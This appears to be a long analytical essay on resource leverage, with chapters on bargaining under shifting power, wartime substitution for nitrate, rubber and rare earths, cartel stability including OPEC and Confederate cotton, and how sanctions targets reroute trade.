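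The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 1,120 to it. If its chance drops to 20 per cent next year, the rising state can then get 1,280 by fighting and will accept no less. Today the rising state can credibly offer at most all of this year's 100, plus 0.95 × (2,000 − 1,280) = 684 from later years. That total of 784 is well short of 1,120, so the declining state fights, although both states know that the war will waste 400. If its chance dropped only to 50 per cent, the rising state could credibly offer 1,240, and the declining state would not fight.

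Under Powell's condition, very patient states go to war when a sudden shift in the probability of winning exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of everything that war destroys. The threshold is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth and about 11 when it destroys a tenth. Slow shifts are safer because the two sides can adjust the terms as they go.

Fearon applied the argument to Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. He pointed out that control of so much oil would have given Iraq considerable bargaining leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, even though Iraq was not going to invade it. The United States, as the prospective target of that leverage, acted before Iraq's position was secure. His other main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing army. A Russian promise to behave modestly in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that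 it wasn't worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war on its own.

Powell's condition is that the declining side can secure a lasting advantage by acting. A war may do that, but a cut-off often doesn't. If an embargo neither extracts something lasting nor slows the target's rise, acting early only makes the leverage run out sooner. So a controller with fading leverage has reason to make one large demand, or to turn to denial or force, but little reason to impose an embargo for its own sake.

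The cost of holding a rival back can also push a controller to act. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about paying to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely. If the burden became too great, he wrote, the United States might have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could. By the same reasoning, if a controller gives up sales worth 10 a year indefinitely to deny its rival a resource, the lost sales have a present value of 200 at a 5 per cent discount rate, and the controller might pay nearly that much to end the contest.

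A target that has nearly finished its substitute must decide whether to reveal its progress. Doing so could persuade the controller to ask for less, or to strike while it still can. By Fearon's account, Japan was in a similar position before its 1904 war with Russia. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they underrated the Japanese army. Japan couldn't correct them without revealing how it planned to win, and they might not have believed it anyway.

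A rising state can sometimes make itself safer by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains. A target could halt work on its substitute or give the controller a share in it, but this would deepen its dependence and encourage further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and the refusal led to war. Powell argues, though, that a concession that shifts power only slightly need not cause a war. A target has less to fear from each small step in dismantling its substitute than from scrapping it all at once.

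### Which concessions outlast the leverage

The controller's best protection against a broken promise is to ask for something that doesn't depend on one.

| Concession | What happens once the target can do without the resource |
|---|---|
| Money already paid, prisoners freed, secrets disclosed | It lasts, because the target can't take it back |
| Weapons or factories destroyed | It lasts until the target finds it worthwhile to rebuild |
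| Territory handed over | It lasts if the new owner can defend it |
| Limits that an outside power enforces | They last as long as that power is willing and strong enough |
| Yearly payments, low tariffs, diplomatic support, promises to refrain from something | They end, unless the target has come to want them for its own reasons |

Many concessions can be reversed at some cost, and the model gives a rough test of which ones will last. If a policy costs the target 10 a year, dropping it is worth 200 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The policy survives if dropping it would cost more than that, for example because firms have built their business around it or because other countries would retaliate. A policy that costs the target 2 a year survives if dropping it would cost more than 40. Small concessions are therefore more likely to survive than large ones, even when both would cost the same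 to drop.

In principle, an outside enforcer can hold the target to a bargain when the target can't bind itself. Powell compares this to arbitration between two companies, which saves both the cost of a lawsuit, but only if the loser can't ignore the ruling. The enforcer must still be able to punish the target once it has grown stronger. Such an enforcer may exist for a middling power, but there may be none for the strongest state, or for an AI more capable than anyone who might hold it to a bargain.

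When a concession is irreversible, the target has to trust the controller instead of the other way round. Once the target has paid 887, it has only the controller's word that the supply will continue, and if it doubts that word, it won't pay. The two can split the exchange into instalments, with each payment buying another period of supply, so that neither can lose much at once. But instalments take time, and the controller can count only on those due before the substitute is ready.

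## Substitution: how targets invent their way out

A target can shorten the time it needs to find a substitute by spending more or accepting a worse replacement. Germany lost access to Chilean nitrate in 1914, and the United States lost nearly all its natural rubber in 1942. In 2010 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that Japanese industry needed. Chemists and engineers found at least a partial substitute each time, but how long it took and how much independence it gave the target varied widely.

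### Why scarcity makes invention pay

Suppose a factory spends 10 a year on a metal, and a new design would save 5 a year by halving the amount it needs. If the price of the metal rises tenfold and the factory can't use less of it in any other way, the same design saves 50, so research that wasn't worth its cost before the shortage may now be worth it. Economists call this directed technical change, where prices influence which inputs inventors try to save.

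How much scarcity encourages invention depends on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.77 between the metal and labour, a tenfold rise in the metal's price relative to wages raises spending on the metal, relative to spending on labour, by about 70 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.39, the same price rise cuts this relative spending by about 60 per cent because factories switch to other inputs, so an invention that reduces use of the metal would save less money. Scarcity therefore encourages invention most when an input is hard to replace, which is also when controlling it gives the most leverage.

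A credible threat can prompt research into substitutes before prices rise. But a company that builds a substitute risks finishing it just as the shortage ends, so governments often take on that risk by paying for the factories or guaranteeing to buy their output. Costs usually fall as producers gain experience, which can make early purchases at a high price worthwhile.

### Nitrate from the air

Nitrate goes into fertiliser and explosives, and before the First World War most of it came from deposits in the Chilean desert. German imports rose from 350,000 tonnes in 1900 to 900,000 in 1912, according to Wikipedia's *History of the Haber process*. Because the country's soil was poor, German chemists had been looking for another source since the 1890s, long before anyone cut off the supply. One early method worked but used a lot of electricity and labour. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed in a laboratory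 that nitrogen from the air could combine with hydrogen to make ammonia. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, scaled up the process for a factory that opened at Oppau in 1913.

Britain's navy could stop nitrate shipments even though Britain didn't own the nitrate. A German squadron off Chile interrupted the trade at the start of the war, until the British sank it near the Falkland Islands in December 1914. The trade then came under British control, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. The blockade closed the German market, which 1914-1918-online describes as Chile's largest until then. Chile's exports still recovered and passed their pre-war level in 1916, because the Allies also needed explosives.

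In late August 1914, Bosch did not expect Oppau to expand significantly any time soon. By the end of the year, the army was short of ammunition, and the government gave ammonia the highest priority. BASF's *1914* describes how Oppau converted the ammonia into nitric acid for the explosives industry. The state heavily subsidised new ammonia plants, according to the trade magazine H2 International, and Germany kept fighting until November 1918. The first factory had opened before the war, four years after Haber's demonstration, so Germany needed only to expand a process that already worked.

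### Synthetic rubber

The United States was less well prepared. When Japan overran Southeast Asia in early 1942, the country lost 97 per cent of its natural rubber, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). About 70 per cent of American rubber went into tyres, for which there was no satisfactory alternative. Synthetic rubber made up less than 1 per cent of American rubber consumption in 1941 (*American Affairs*).

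Russian and German chemists had already worked out how to make the gas butadiene and turn it into rubber, and by 1938 the chemical group I.G. Farben had a version good enough for tyres. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, describes how Standard Oil of New Jersey acquired the American rights through a patent-sharing agreement with I.G. Farben. Standard explained the process to American military officials in January 1939.

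By November 1940 the government had a plan based on Standard's proposal. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled it the following February because he didn't want to pay for "expensive plants" outside an emergency. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

The government then paid for 51 plants, owned them and paid companies a fixed fee to run them. The first butadiene plant was ready in April 1943. An official committee had planned on 400,000 long tons of the main synthetic rubber that year, but the plants delivered less than half. Synthetic rubber did not become plentiful until 1944, about two years after the cut-off.

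The choice of process caused some of the delay. Butadiene can come from petroleum or alcohol, and Standard's plan used only petroleum, which suited an oil company and promised lower costs after the war. But the petroleum plants needed more equipment and relied on untested methods. The alcohol plants, which the government added later, made about three-quarters of the butadiene produced up to June 1944. Field concludes that concentrating on alcohol from the start would have been faster and cheaper.

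Meanwhile Americans had to use less rubber. In *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which they expected to make tyres last nearly 40 per cent longer. They also called for nationwide petrol rationing purely to reduce driving, even though the country had plenty of oil.

Three weeks after Singapore fell, Congress also voted $45 million for guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, had recommended subsidising 400,000 acres of it, but his report had no effect.

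The plants cost about $700 million to build and about $1.46 billion to run for two years, roughly as much in total as the Manhattan Project. They made about 3 billion pounds of rubber, at an average cost of 72 cents a pound. Natural rubber had cost 20 cents or less before the war.

Field estimates that the government could have bought and stored the same amount of natural rubber in advance for $780 million. Jones had objected that heavy buying would raise the price, but on Field's figures the stockpile would have cost as much as the synthetic programme only if the price had more than tripled, to about 66 cents. The comparison leaves out the value of the plants after the war. Stored rubber also keeps for only three to five years, so a government that bought too early would have had to replace it.

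### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, mostly in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts and electronics. China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent. In September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with its coast guard, and China reportedly halted all rare earth shipments to Japan. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the metal.

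Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and several Western firms announced efforts to use less of these metals or none at all. A South Korean company, Daesung Electric, patented a position sensor that needed no rare earth magnets, and the patent cited "a cost problem due to the recent increase of the rare earth price". *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such responses formed a general pattern.

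They calculated how much each manufacturing industry relied on five of the metals, directly and through its suppliers, and gave more weight to metals that are chemically hard to replace. They then collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and used GPT-4, a language model, to assign each patent to an industry and pick out those describing ways to make better use of the metals or avoid them. They compared heavily exposed industries with less exposed ones, before and after 2010.

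Outside China, industries with exposure one standard deviation higher had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after the restrictions began. Their exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, relative to other industries and to the years before 2010. The export effect was large in Japan but close to zero and statistically unclear in the United States. Within China, where the metals remained abundant, exposed industries showed no clear gain in patents or exports.

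Growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines might explain some of this, since both use rare earth magnets. Alfaro and colleagues adjust for demand and subsidies, and point out that the surge in patents faded after the restrictions ended in 2015, even though the green industries kept growing. But the patent count is a loose measure of substitution. GPT-4 included a patent for golf balls made of rubber produced with a neodymium catalyst, which uses a rare earth instead of replacing one.

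The export figures show only that exposed industries did better than others in the same country, so the country as a whole could still have lost. To estimate the overall effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade in which companies choose what to invent. In the model, the restrictions reduce GDP outside China by 0.013 to 0.029 per cent, depending on the region. If technology can't change, the losses are about three times as large, at 0.041 to 0.076 per cent, and China's own gain rises from 0.056 to about 0.15 per cent. Alfaro and colleagues set the strength of the inventive response to match the patent data, so the model estimates how that response affected GDP but can't confirm that it happened. The model also doesn't include time, so it can't show how many years the adjustment takes.

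### Why China still dominated refining

Fifteen years later, China's share of mining had fallen from 98 to about 60 per cent, but it still did about 90 per cent of the processing that turns ore into usable metals. Separating rare earths is slow because they are chemically alike, and dirty because most of their ores contain radioactive thorium. Lynas, an Australian company, won approval for a refinery in Malaysia in 2007 and started production there in 2013. China kept its restrictions for only about five years. It lifted them in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and cheap supplies returned.

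In an invented example, a newcomer starts building a refinery when a restriction begins. The refinery costs 1,000, takes five years to build, and then makes 10 units a year at a running cost of 60 each. The controller normally sells at 50, but the price rises to 200 during the restriction. If the restriction lasts ten years, the refinery earns 1,400 a year after running costs for the last five. If it ends as the refinery opens, every unit sells at a loss once the price returns to 50, and the owners lose their 1,000. A government could guarantee them 80 a unit, which would repay the building cost in five years (ignoring interest), but this would cost taxpayers 300 a year for as long as the market price stayed at 50.

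Mountain Pass in California, once the world's main source of rare earths, had a similar history. It reopened after the crisis, closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and restarted only in 2018, with a Chinese company holding a minority stake. The users' inventions also hurt such mines, because factories that needed less of the metals helped bring the price down.

Paying for a substitute does not always end a supplier's leverage. If the substitute costs more to run than the original costs to buy, the target will go back to the original once supply resumes, unless somebody keeps paying the difference. The supplier can then restrict supply again.

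Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that China's leverage is a "single-use weapon", because each restriction prompts other governments to fund alternatives. After 2010, Japan diversified its suppliers and invested in production overseas. Yet Camba also says that cheap, reliable Chinese imports discouraged others from building alternatives, and China still had enough leverage to impose new restrictions in 2025. The refineries now under construction could significantly reduce that leverage by the early 2030s, if they open as planned and stay in business through the next fall in prices.

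### What made substitution fast or slow

| | Nitrate in Germany | Rubber in the United States | Rare earths outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's share | Most nitrate came from Chile, and Britain controlled the route | 97% of American supply | 98% of world mining |
| Trigger | Blockade from 1914 | Japanese conquest in early 1942 | Quota cut and dispute with Japan in 2010 |
| Time to substitute | Four years from laboratory to factory, completed before the war | About two years from the cut-off to plentiful synthetic rubber | Incomplete after 15 years |
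| Cost | Heavy state subsidies | About $2.2 billion | 0.01–0.03% of GDP in the model by Alfaro and colleagues |

Existing science helped Germany and the United States, but it can't explain the difference between rubber and rare earths, because Western chemists developed the main methods of separating rare earths decades ago.

Practical knowledge is harder to get than a formula. In 1938 and 1939, German experts brought American tyre companies test results, sample tyres and advice on mixing the new rubber, so the United States learned part of the craft from a future enemy. After the First World War, France wanted to close BASF's ammonia plants. Bosch talked the French out of it but had to let them use the patent, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. Even so, companies outside Germany struggled until the mid-1920s to develop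 rival processes.

Equipment and scale also mattered. The rubber programme needed hundreds of thousands of tons a year, and its plants competed with other war industries for boilers, pumps, valves and stainless steel. Rare earth users need far less material, which makes stockpiling easier. The carmakers Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply, according to Camba. But a small market also gives investors little reason to build a refinery. This is especially true of scarcer metals such as dysprosium and terbium, which are particularly complex to separate.

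The biggest difference was how far the new industries were protected from the product they were replacing. The blockade kept cheap Chilean nitrate out of Germany for four years, and Japan's conquests did the same for Asian rubber in the United States. Alfaro and colleagues cite a similar finding by the economist Réka Juhász, that mechanised cotton spinning in France grew more in the regions that Napoleon's blockade of British trade best protected from British competition. China never cut its customers off so completely, and it restored their access after five years.

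### Surviving a cut-off without matching the original

Nitric acid made from synthetic ammonia is the same substance as nitric acid made from Chilean nitrate, so Germany lost no quality by switching. Synthetic rubber, however, was worse than natural rubber. It overheated when flexed, and blending it with natural rubber and shaping the mixture took up to a third more labour. At the end of the war, tyres for aircraft and large trucks still had to be made entirely of natural rubber.

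Officials had badly underestimated how much natural rubber the United States would still need. In 1942 the government agency in charge of rubber expected it to meet no more than 10 per cent of the country's rubber needs. By the end of the war the actual figure was about 30 per cent, according to Solo. Factories had more synthetic rubber than they could use by 1944, but the stock of natural rubber fell from 634,000 long tons in April 1942 to 94,000 at the end of 1944. Officials forecast that this stock would run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan.

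Germany, which had started earlier, went further in replacing natural rubber. The Nazi government made synthetic rubber part of its plan for self-sufficiency in 1934. According to Solo's figures, natural rubber made up 97,000 of Germany's 131,000 tons of rubber in 1938, but only 4,000 of 144,000 in 1943. The minimum share of natural rubber therefore depended on how long a country had prepared and what quality it would accept, as well as on chemistry.

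A target that only needs to survive can accept much worse substitutes than one that has to compete. An electric car can use magnets without rare earths, for instance, but its motor will be about 30 per cent heavier. A government might accept the extra weight in an emergency, while a carmaker with rivals in China would probably go back to rare earths as soon as it could.

The United States still depended on natural rubber after World War II, even though it had a large synthetic rubber industry. When the Korean War began in 1950, the government rushed to buy natural rubber again. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson urged the country to "stockpile and conserve rubber as if our very lives depended upon it".

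## Cartels: how controllers fall out and new suppliers enter

In 1950 the United States bought natural rubber from Malaya, Indonesia and several other countries, none of which could have cut off the supply alone. Most scarce resources have several suppliers, so leverage over a buyer usually depends on the suppliers acting together. If they control nearly all of the supply, they lose much of their leverage when even a small partner leaves, as in the earlier figures for finance.

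A cartel is a group of producers that agree to sell less, or charge more, than they would if they competed. Most cartels want profit rather than political concessions, but economists have studied hundreds of them, and their histories are the best evidence on how long rival suppliers can keep cooperating.

### Why each member gains by cheating

Suppose four countries mine a metal at a cost of 20 a unit, and the price is 100 minus the number of units they sell between them. They earn the most as a group if each sells 10 units, for a total of 40 at a price of 60. But if three of them keep to 10, the fourth earns the most by selling 25.

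| | Price | Profit of the fourth country | Profit of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sell 10 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| The fourth sells 25, the others 10 | 45 | 625 | 250 |
| All four compete and sell 16 | 36 | 256 | 256 |

The country that cheats gains 225, and the others lose a total of 450. If the others respond by competing too, each country ends up selling 16 units, because at that point none can gain by changing its output alone.

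The prospect of losing future profits can deter cheating. A member that cheats earns an extra 225 a year until the others notice, and from then on 144 a year less than the agreement would have paid. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, cheating pays only if it stays secret for about ten years. At 25 per cent, which might describe a producer close to bankruptcy, two years is enough. Cheating is also more tempting when the cartel has more members. If ten countries shared the same market, about six years of secrecy would be enough at 5 per cent.

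The high price also attracts outsiders. A newcomer with costs of 40 a unit would lose money at the competitive price of 36 but would make 20 on every unit at the cartel's price of 60.

### What holds a cartel together

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels averaged 7.4 members and were mostly in industries that a few firms dominated. About 80 per cent exchanged figures on sales, output or prices so that members could check on one another. A similar share divided up customers or territories, which makes it easier to notice when one member takes another's business.

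A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members that sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that was well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. This took away much of the gain from overselling, whether the producer had cheated or had met unexpected demand. Cartels with such schemes were significantly less likely to break up.

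Only 19 per cent of the cartels retaliated against cheats, and those cartels were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may not have caused the collapses, since the cartels with the most cheating also have the most to punish. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that a cartel that has to punish its members is not stable.

More than a third of the cartels also tried to keep outsiders away, for example by buying up competitors, refusing to license technology or starting price wars against particular firms.

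### How long cartels last and why they end

The 81 cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7, a standard deviation of 5.8 and a range from 1 to 29. *What Determines Cartel Success?*, an earlier survey by the same economists (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), found averages between 3.7 and 10 years in samples going back to the nineteenth century. Many cartels failed within a year, while a few lasted decades.

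| What ended the 81 cartels | Share | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by the authorities, including after complaints | 60% | 7.8 years |
| A member confessing in return for amnesty | 21% | 10.3 years |
| Growing competition from outsiders | 9% | 6.4 years |
| Cheating | 7% | 7.7 years |
| Unknown | 2% | 4.5 years |

These figures overstate the importance of the law, because companies tend to confess when a cartel no longer pays. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel had lost most of its effect on prices because a large rival, Monsanto, refused to join, and Rhône-Poulenc reported it to the authorities. It kept quiet about a second cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

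Prosecutors can't break up a cartel of governments, so older cartels, many of them legal at the time, are a better guide. The 2006 survey included case studies of 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries. New competitors ended just over a third of them, disputes over how to share the gains about a quarter, wars 15 per cent, and legal action a little over 10 per cent. Cheating ended only three, although many cartels tolerated some of it for years.

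Competition from outsiders can end a cartel quickly. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year.

The evidence on impatience is mixed. In the 2010 study, cartels with a member near bankruptcy were more likely to fail, but market interest rates made no difference. *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow of more than 500 American prosecutions, found more break-ups when real interest rates were high.

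All these samples have gaps. The sample of 81 includes only cartels that the authorities caught. They probably miss many that collapse within months, which would make the average duration too long. Other undetected cartels may have lasted longer than those in the sample. Historians tend to choose cartels that left good records or had eventful histories. Levenstein and Suslow also exclude state-run cartels, the best known of which is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), because governments want political influence and economic stability as well as profit.

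### The oil embargo of 1973

Some Arab producers had already tried oil embargoes in 1956 and 1967 (Colgan 2013). Both times, the United States could pump more of its own oil to make up the shortfall, but by 1973 it had almost no spare capacity.

On 16 October 1973, ten days into the Arab-Israeli war, OPEC raised its posted price by 70 per cent. The posted price was the official figure used to calculate the taxes and royalties that oil companies paid to the producing countries. A day later the Arab producers, meeting separately, agreed to cut output by 5 per cent a month until Israel left the territory it had occupied in 1967. They then stopped selling oil to the United States.

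The 1973 Arab oil embargo on the United States had little effect by itself, because oil companies sent Arab oil elsewhere and non-Arab oil to America. Arab producers also cut output, which affected every importer. The cuts removed only about 2 to 4 per cent of world supply for a few months, but buyers panicked, and the posted price rose from about $3 a barrel to $11.65 by January 1974. In the United States, price controls made the shortages worse by stopping petrol prices from rising enough to reduce demand.

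The producers were never fully united. Iraq refused to join the cuts, and Iran, a non-Arab member of OPEC, kept selling.

The political gains were modest. In November the nine countries of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation, and Japan followed. The Arab producers rewarded both by exempting them from further cuts. American diplomats helped arrange a limited Israeli withdrawal near the Suez Canal in January 1974, but the United States went on arming Israel. The producers lifted the embargo in March, while Israel still held most of the territory. *Chokepoints seldom last* (2026), an opinion column in The Spectator Australia, calls the embargo a political success because its aim was revenge, which is easy to achieve, but the embargo failed to achieve the producers' own demand.

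### How consumers escaped

The higher price lasted much longer than the embargo and funded the alternatives. In November 1974 the main importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to share oil in an emergency. Members must now also hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. These stocks can cover the first months of a cut-off, but they can't replace a lost supplier.

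Importers also reduced their need for oil. A 1975 American law required carmakers to roughly double the fuel economy of their new cars by 1985. France began building nuclear power stations on a large scale, and electricity companies in other countries switched from oil to coal.

New supplies came from places where oil was expensive to produce, such as Alaska and the North Sea. Companies had found oil in both before the embargo, but high oil prices made it much more attractive to develop. Congress approved the Alaskan pipeline in November 1973, and oil began to flow through it in 1977.

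The Iranian revolution of 1979 pushed oil prices above $30 a barrel, which made all these alternatives even more profitable. By 1985 OPEC was selling little more than half as much oil as in 1979. Saudi Arabia had made most of the cuts that kept the price up, reducing its output from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 3 million, while other members exceeded their quotas. In late 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped defending the price and began to win back customers by charging less. The price fell from nearly $30 to around $10 by mid-1986.

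The high prices lasted about 12 years, longer than the average cartel lasts. OPEC's share of the world's oil supply fell from half in 1974 to a third in 2015, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015).

### Was OPEC really a cartel?

Levi and Colgan, in *Does OPEC Matter?*, disagreed about whether OPEC has much influence on the oil market. Colgan accepts that it did in 1973, but argues that there is no good evidence that it has acted as a cartel since it introduced quotas in 1982. He bases this on four tests:

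- Countries' oil output grew about as fast in the five years after they joined OPEC as in the five years before.
- From 1982 to 2009, OPEC as a whole produced more than its quotas allowed 96 per cent of the time. The nine main members exceeded theirs by an average of 10 per cent.
- Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8 per cent of the month-to-month variation in those nine members' output.
- After adjusting for factors such as oil reserves per person and investment risk, members did not use up their reserves significantly more slowly than other producers.

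Widespread cheating would not by itself prove that OPEC has little effect, because a cartel that expects its members to produce 10 per cent too much can set its quotas lower. Comparing members with non-members avoids this problem, but the comparison isn't precise enough to rule out a real effect. OPEC members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 per cent less than Colgan's model predicts, or 2 per cent of the world market in 2009. He considers that too little to have a major effect on prices. But the cuts of 1973 were not much larger, although they came suddenly and other producers had no time to make up for them.

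If no producer held back output, the cheapest oil would generally come out of the ground first. *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, by Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, estimates that the world spent $744 billion more than necessary on extracting oil between 1970 and 2014, and that market power accounts for 14.1 to 21.9 per cent of this. An earlier version, *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (2017), puts that part at $105–163 billion and attributes it to OPEC, whose lowest-cost producers left oil in the ground while others pumped more expensive oil.

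Both findings could be right, because Saudi Arabia could have held back its own oil without OPEC's help. Colgan's results weakly support this idea. This kind of leverage doesn't depend on partners keeping their promises, but a country that cuts production alone also bears the whole cost, which is why Saudi Arabia stopped in 1985.

### OPEC in 2026

The United Arab Emirates, an OPEC member since 1967, left the organization on 1 May 2026. It also left OPEC+, the wider alliance that includes Russia and Kazakhstan. The Emirates had built far more production capacity than it could use under its quota. *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) describes years of growing tension before the break.

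The exit reduces OPEC's share of world crude output from 35 to 31 per cent, according to American government figures in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). When a coalition's share is this low, losing a member weakens its leverage much less than it would if the coalition had near-total control.

It is too early to tell how well the remaining members will cooperate, because the war between Iran and the United States has limited supply more than any quota. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, was above $117 a barrel at the start of November, according to The National's *Opec+ holds December oil output targets steady as Iran war disrupts supply* (2026). MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reports that most of the alliance's Gulf members were pumping well below their targets. Keeping those targets unchanged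 therefore did not require them to hold back any oil.

OPEC+ members are already arguing about future quotas. The alliance is assessing how much each country could produce, and a country with a higher figure can claim a bigger quota. On 29 November Iraq held up the assessment, and the meeting ended without agreement on key issues for 2027 (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). The alliance then postponed the decision until June 2027 (Waters, *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*). Disputes like this one, over shares rather than secret cheating, have ended many other cartels.

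### The Confederacy's cotton

OPEC's members earned more per barrel while they restricted output, whereas Southern cotton planters gave up their income altogether when they withheld their cotton to try to force Britain to support them in the American Civil War.

In 1860 the South supplied about four-fifths of the raw cotton that Britain imported, and British mills employed more than 400,000 people. The South Carolina senator James Henry Hammond had declared in 1858 that "cotton is king". When the Civil War began in 1861, many southerners expected a shortage to make Britain recognise the Confederacy and break the Union's naval blockade. The Confederate government never passed a formal embargo, but planters, merchants and local committees withheld most of the new crop from export.

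The timing was poor because record harvests in 1859 and 1860 had filled British warehouses with raw cotton and unsold cloth, which delayed the worst shortage until the second half of 1862. The price of cotton eventually rose to about four times its pre-war level, and by the end of 1862 nearly half a million people in the cotton districts depended on relief.

Other growers responded to the high price. India's share of British cotton imports rose from about 15 per cent in 1860 to 75 per cent in 1862, though total imports fell by more than half, so India's shipments only about doubled. Egypt's exports grew roughly fivefold between 1860 and 1865. Indian cotton had shorter fibres that broke more easily, so mills had to adapt their machines.

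Britain never recognised the Confederacy. The cabinet discussed offering to mediate in the autumn of 1862, when the shortage was near its worst, but decided against it. Recognition risked a war with the Union that would have endangered Canada and British shipping, and Britain also bought a lot of northern wheat. Slavery made an alliance harder to defend to the public, and the Confederate army had just retreated from Maryland. The cut-off caused hardship in Britain but did not win recognition, because recognition looked likely to do Britain more harm than the shortage.

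The embargo also hurt the South's war effort. In 1861 the Union had too few ships to enforce its blockade properly, so the Confederacy could have exported cotton to pay for weapons. By the time it wanted to sell, the blockade was much tighter. Some planters sold to northern traders anyway. By the late 1870s, American cotton had regained its old share of the British market because it was better than most of the alternatives.

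### When the coalition wants denial

A coalition that wants to keep a resource from a rival, like the one behind the controls on AI chips, has a harder task than a cartel that wants profit. In the metal example, a loyal cartel member earns 400 instead of 256. Members of the coalition give up sales and get only a weaker rival in return, which benefits every member, including any that keep selling.

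Suppose each of four countries values keeping a rival weak at 300 a year, the rival would gain 700 a year from the resource, and any one of the four could supply all the rival needs. A country that defects loses 300, but the rival can pay it up to 700. The other three would lose 900 between them, so they could afford to pay that country 400 to stay. But any of the four could threaten to defect, and the 1,200 they gain in total from denial is less than the 2,800 needed to give each of them 700.

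The rival is also the sort of customer that most tempts a seller to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow cite the economist George Stigler's argument that large buyers make cartels less stable, because a seller can win much of the market with a single secret deal. In the metal example, a country that sold all 40 units to one buyer at 59 would make 1,560 instead of 400. A government that badly needs the resource may offer far more than the usual price.

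Unlike illegal cartels, governments can sign treaties, inspect one another's exports openly, and threaten to withdraw military protection from an ally that sells.

A coalition that withholds a resource from a target is less able than a profit-seeking cartel to keep out new suppliers. A cartel can cut its price to drive a newcomer out, much as cheap Chinese rare earths undercut other countries' mines and refineries after 2015. To do the same, a denial coalition would have to sell the target the resource it wants to withhold, so any new supplier has that market to itself.

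## Sanctions: how targets reroute trade and adapt

The United States, the European Union, Japan and their allies controlled most of the world's supply of advanced electronics when they stopped selling them to Russia in 2022. Russian weapons factories still got Western chips through traders in countries that hadn't joined the ban. Targets of sanctions, which are restrictions on trade or finance that governments impose for political ends, nearly always find such workarounds. The remaining leverage depends on how much the workarounds cost the target and how long the target takes to find them.

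### Ways around a ban

The simplest way around a ban is resale through a third country. A European distributor sells parts to a trading company in Turkey, Hong Kong or Kyrgyzstan, which resells them to Russia, perhaps without the distributor knowing. Front companies hide the real buyer, and when a government blacklists one, its owners can register another. Traders also relabel goods, for example by declaring a controlled chip as an ordinary one on customs forms, or move oil between tankers at sea to obscure its origin.

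Paying for goods can be harder than shipping them, because most large banks need access to dollars. After Western governments cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT in 2022, Russian importers turned to the Chinese yuan, smaller foreign banks, and agents who charge a commission to pay suppliers. In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Several Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, including some for legal goods.

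Suppliers also charge a premium for the risk. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies estimated in 2025 that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods had risen by 87 per cent since 2021 for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for everyone else. That implies a premium of about 72 per cent, although average prices also rise when buyers switch to better models.

### How evasion turns a ban into a tax

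Suppose a factory values a component at 100 and used to buy it for 20. A ban that no one can evade costs the factory 80 per component. If a smuggler can deliver the same component for 35, the ban costs the factory only the extra 15 it pays the smuggler, and the largest concession the controller can demand falls from 80 to 15.

The price premium usually understates the target's full loss. Smuggled parts may arrive late or turn out to be fakes, and the manufacturer won't repair them. The target also gets fewer goods, because some never arrive. Bhattathiripad and Veetil allow for leakage in their simulated cut-offs by shrinking forbidden trade links without quite eliminating them.

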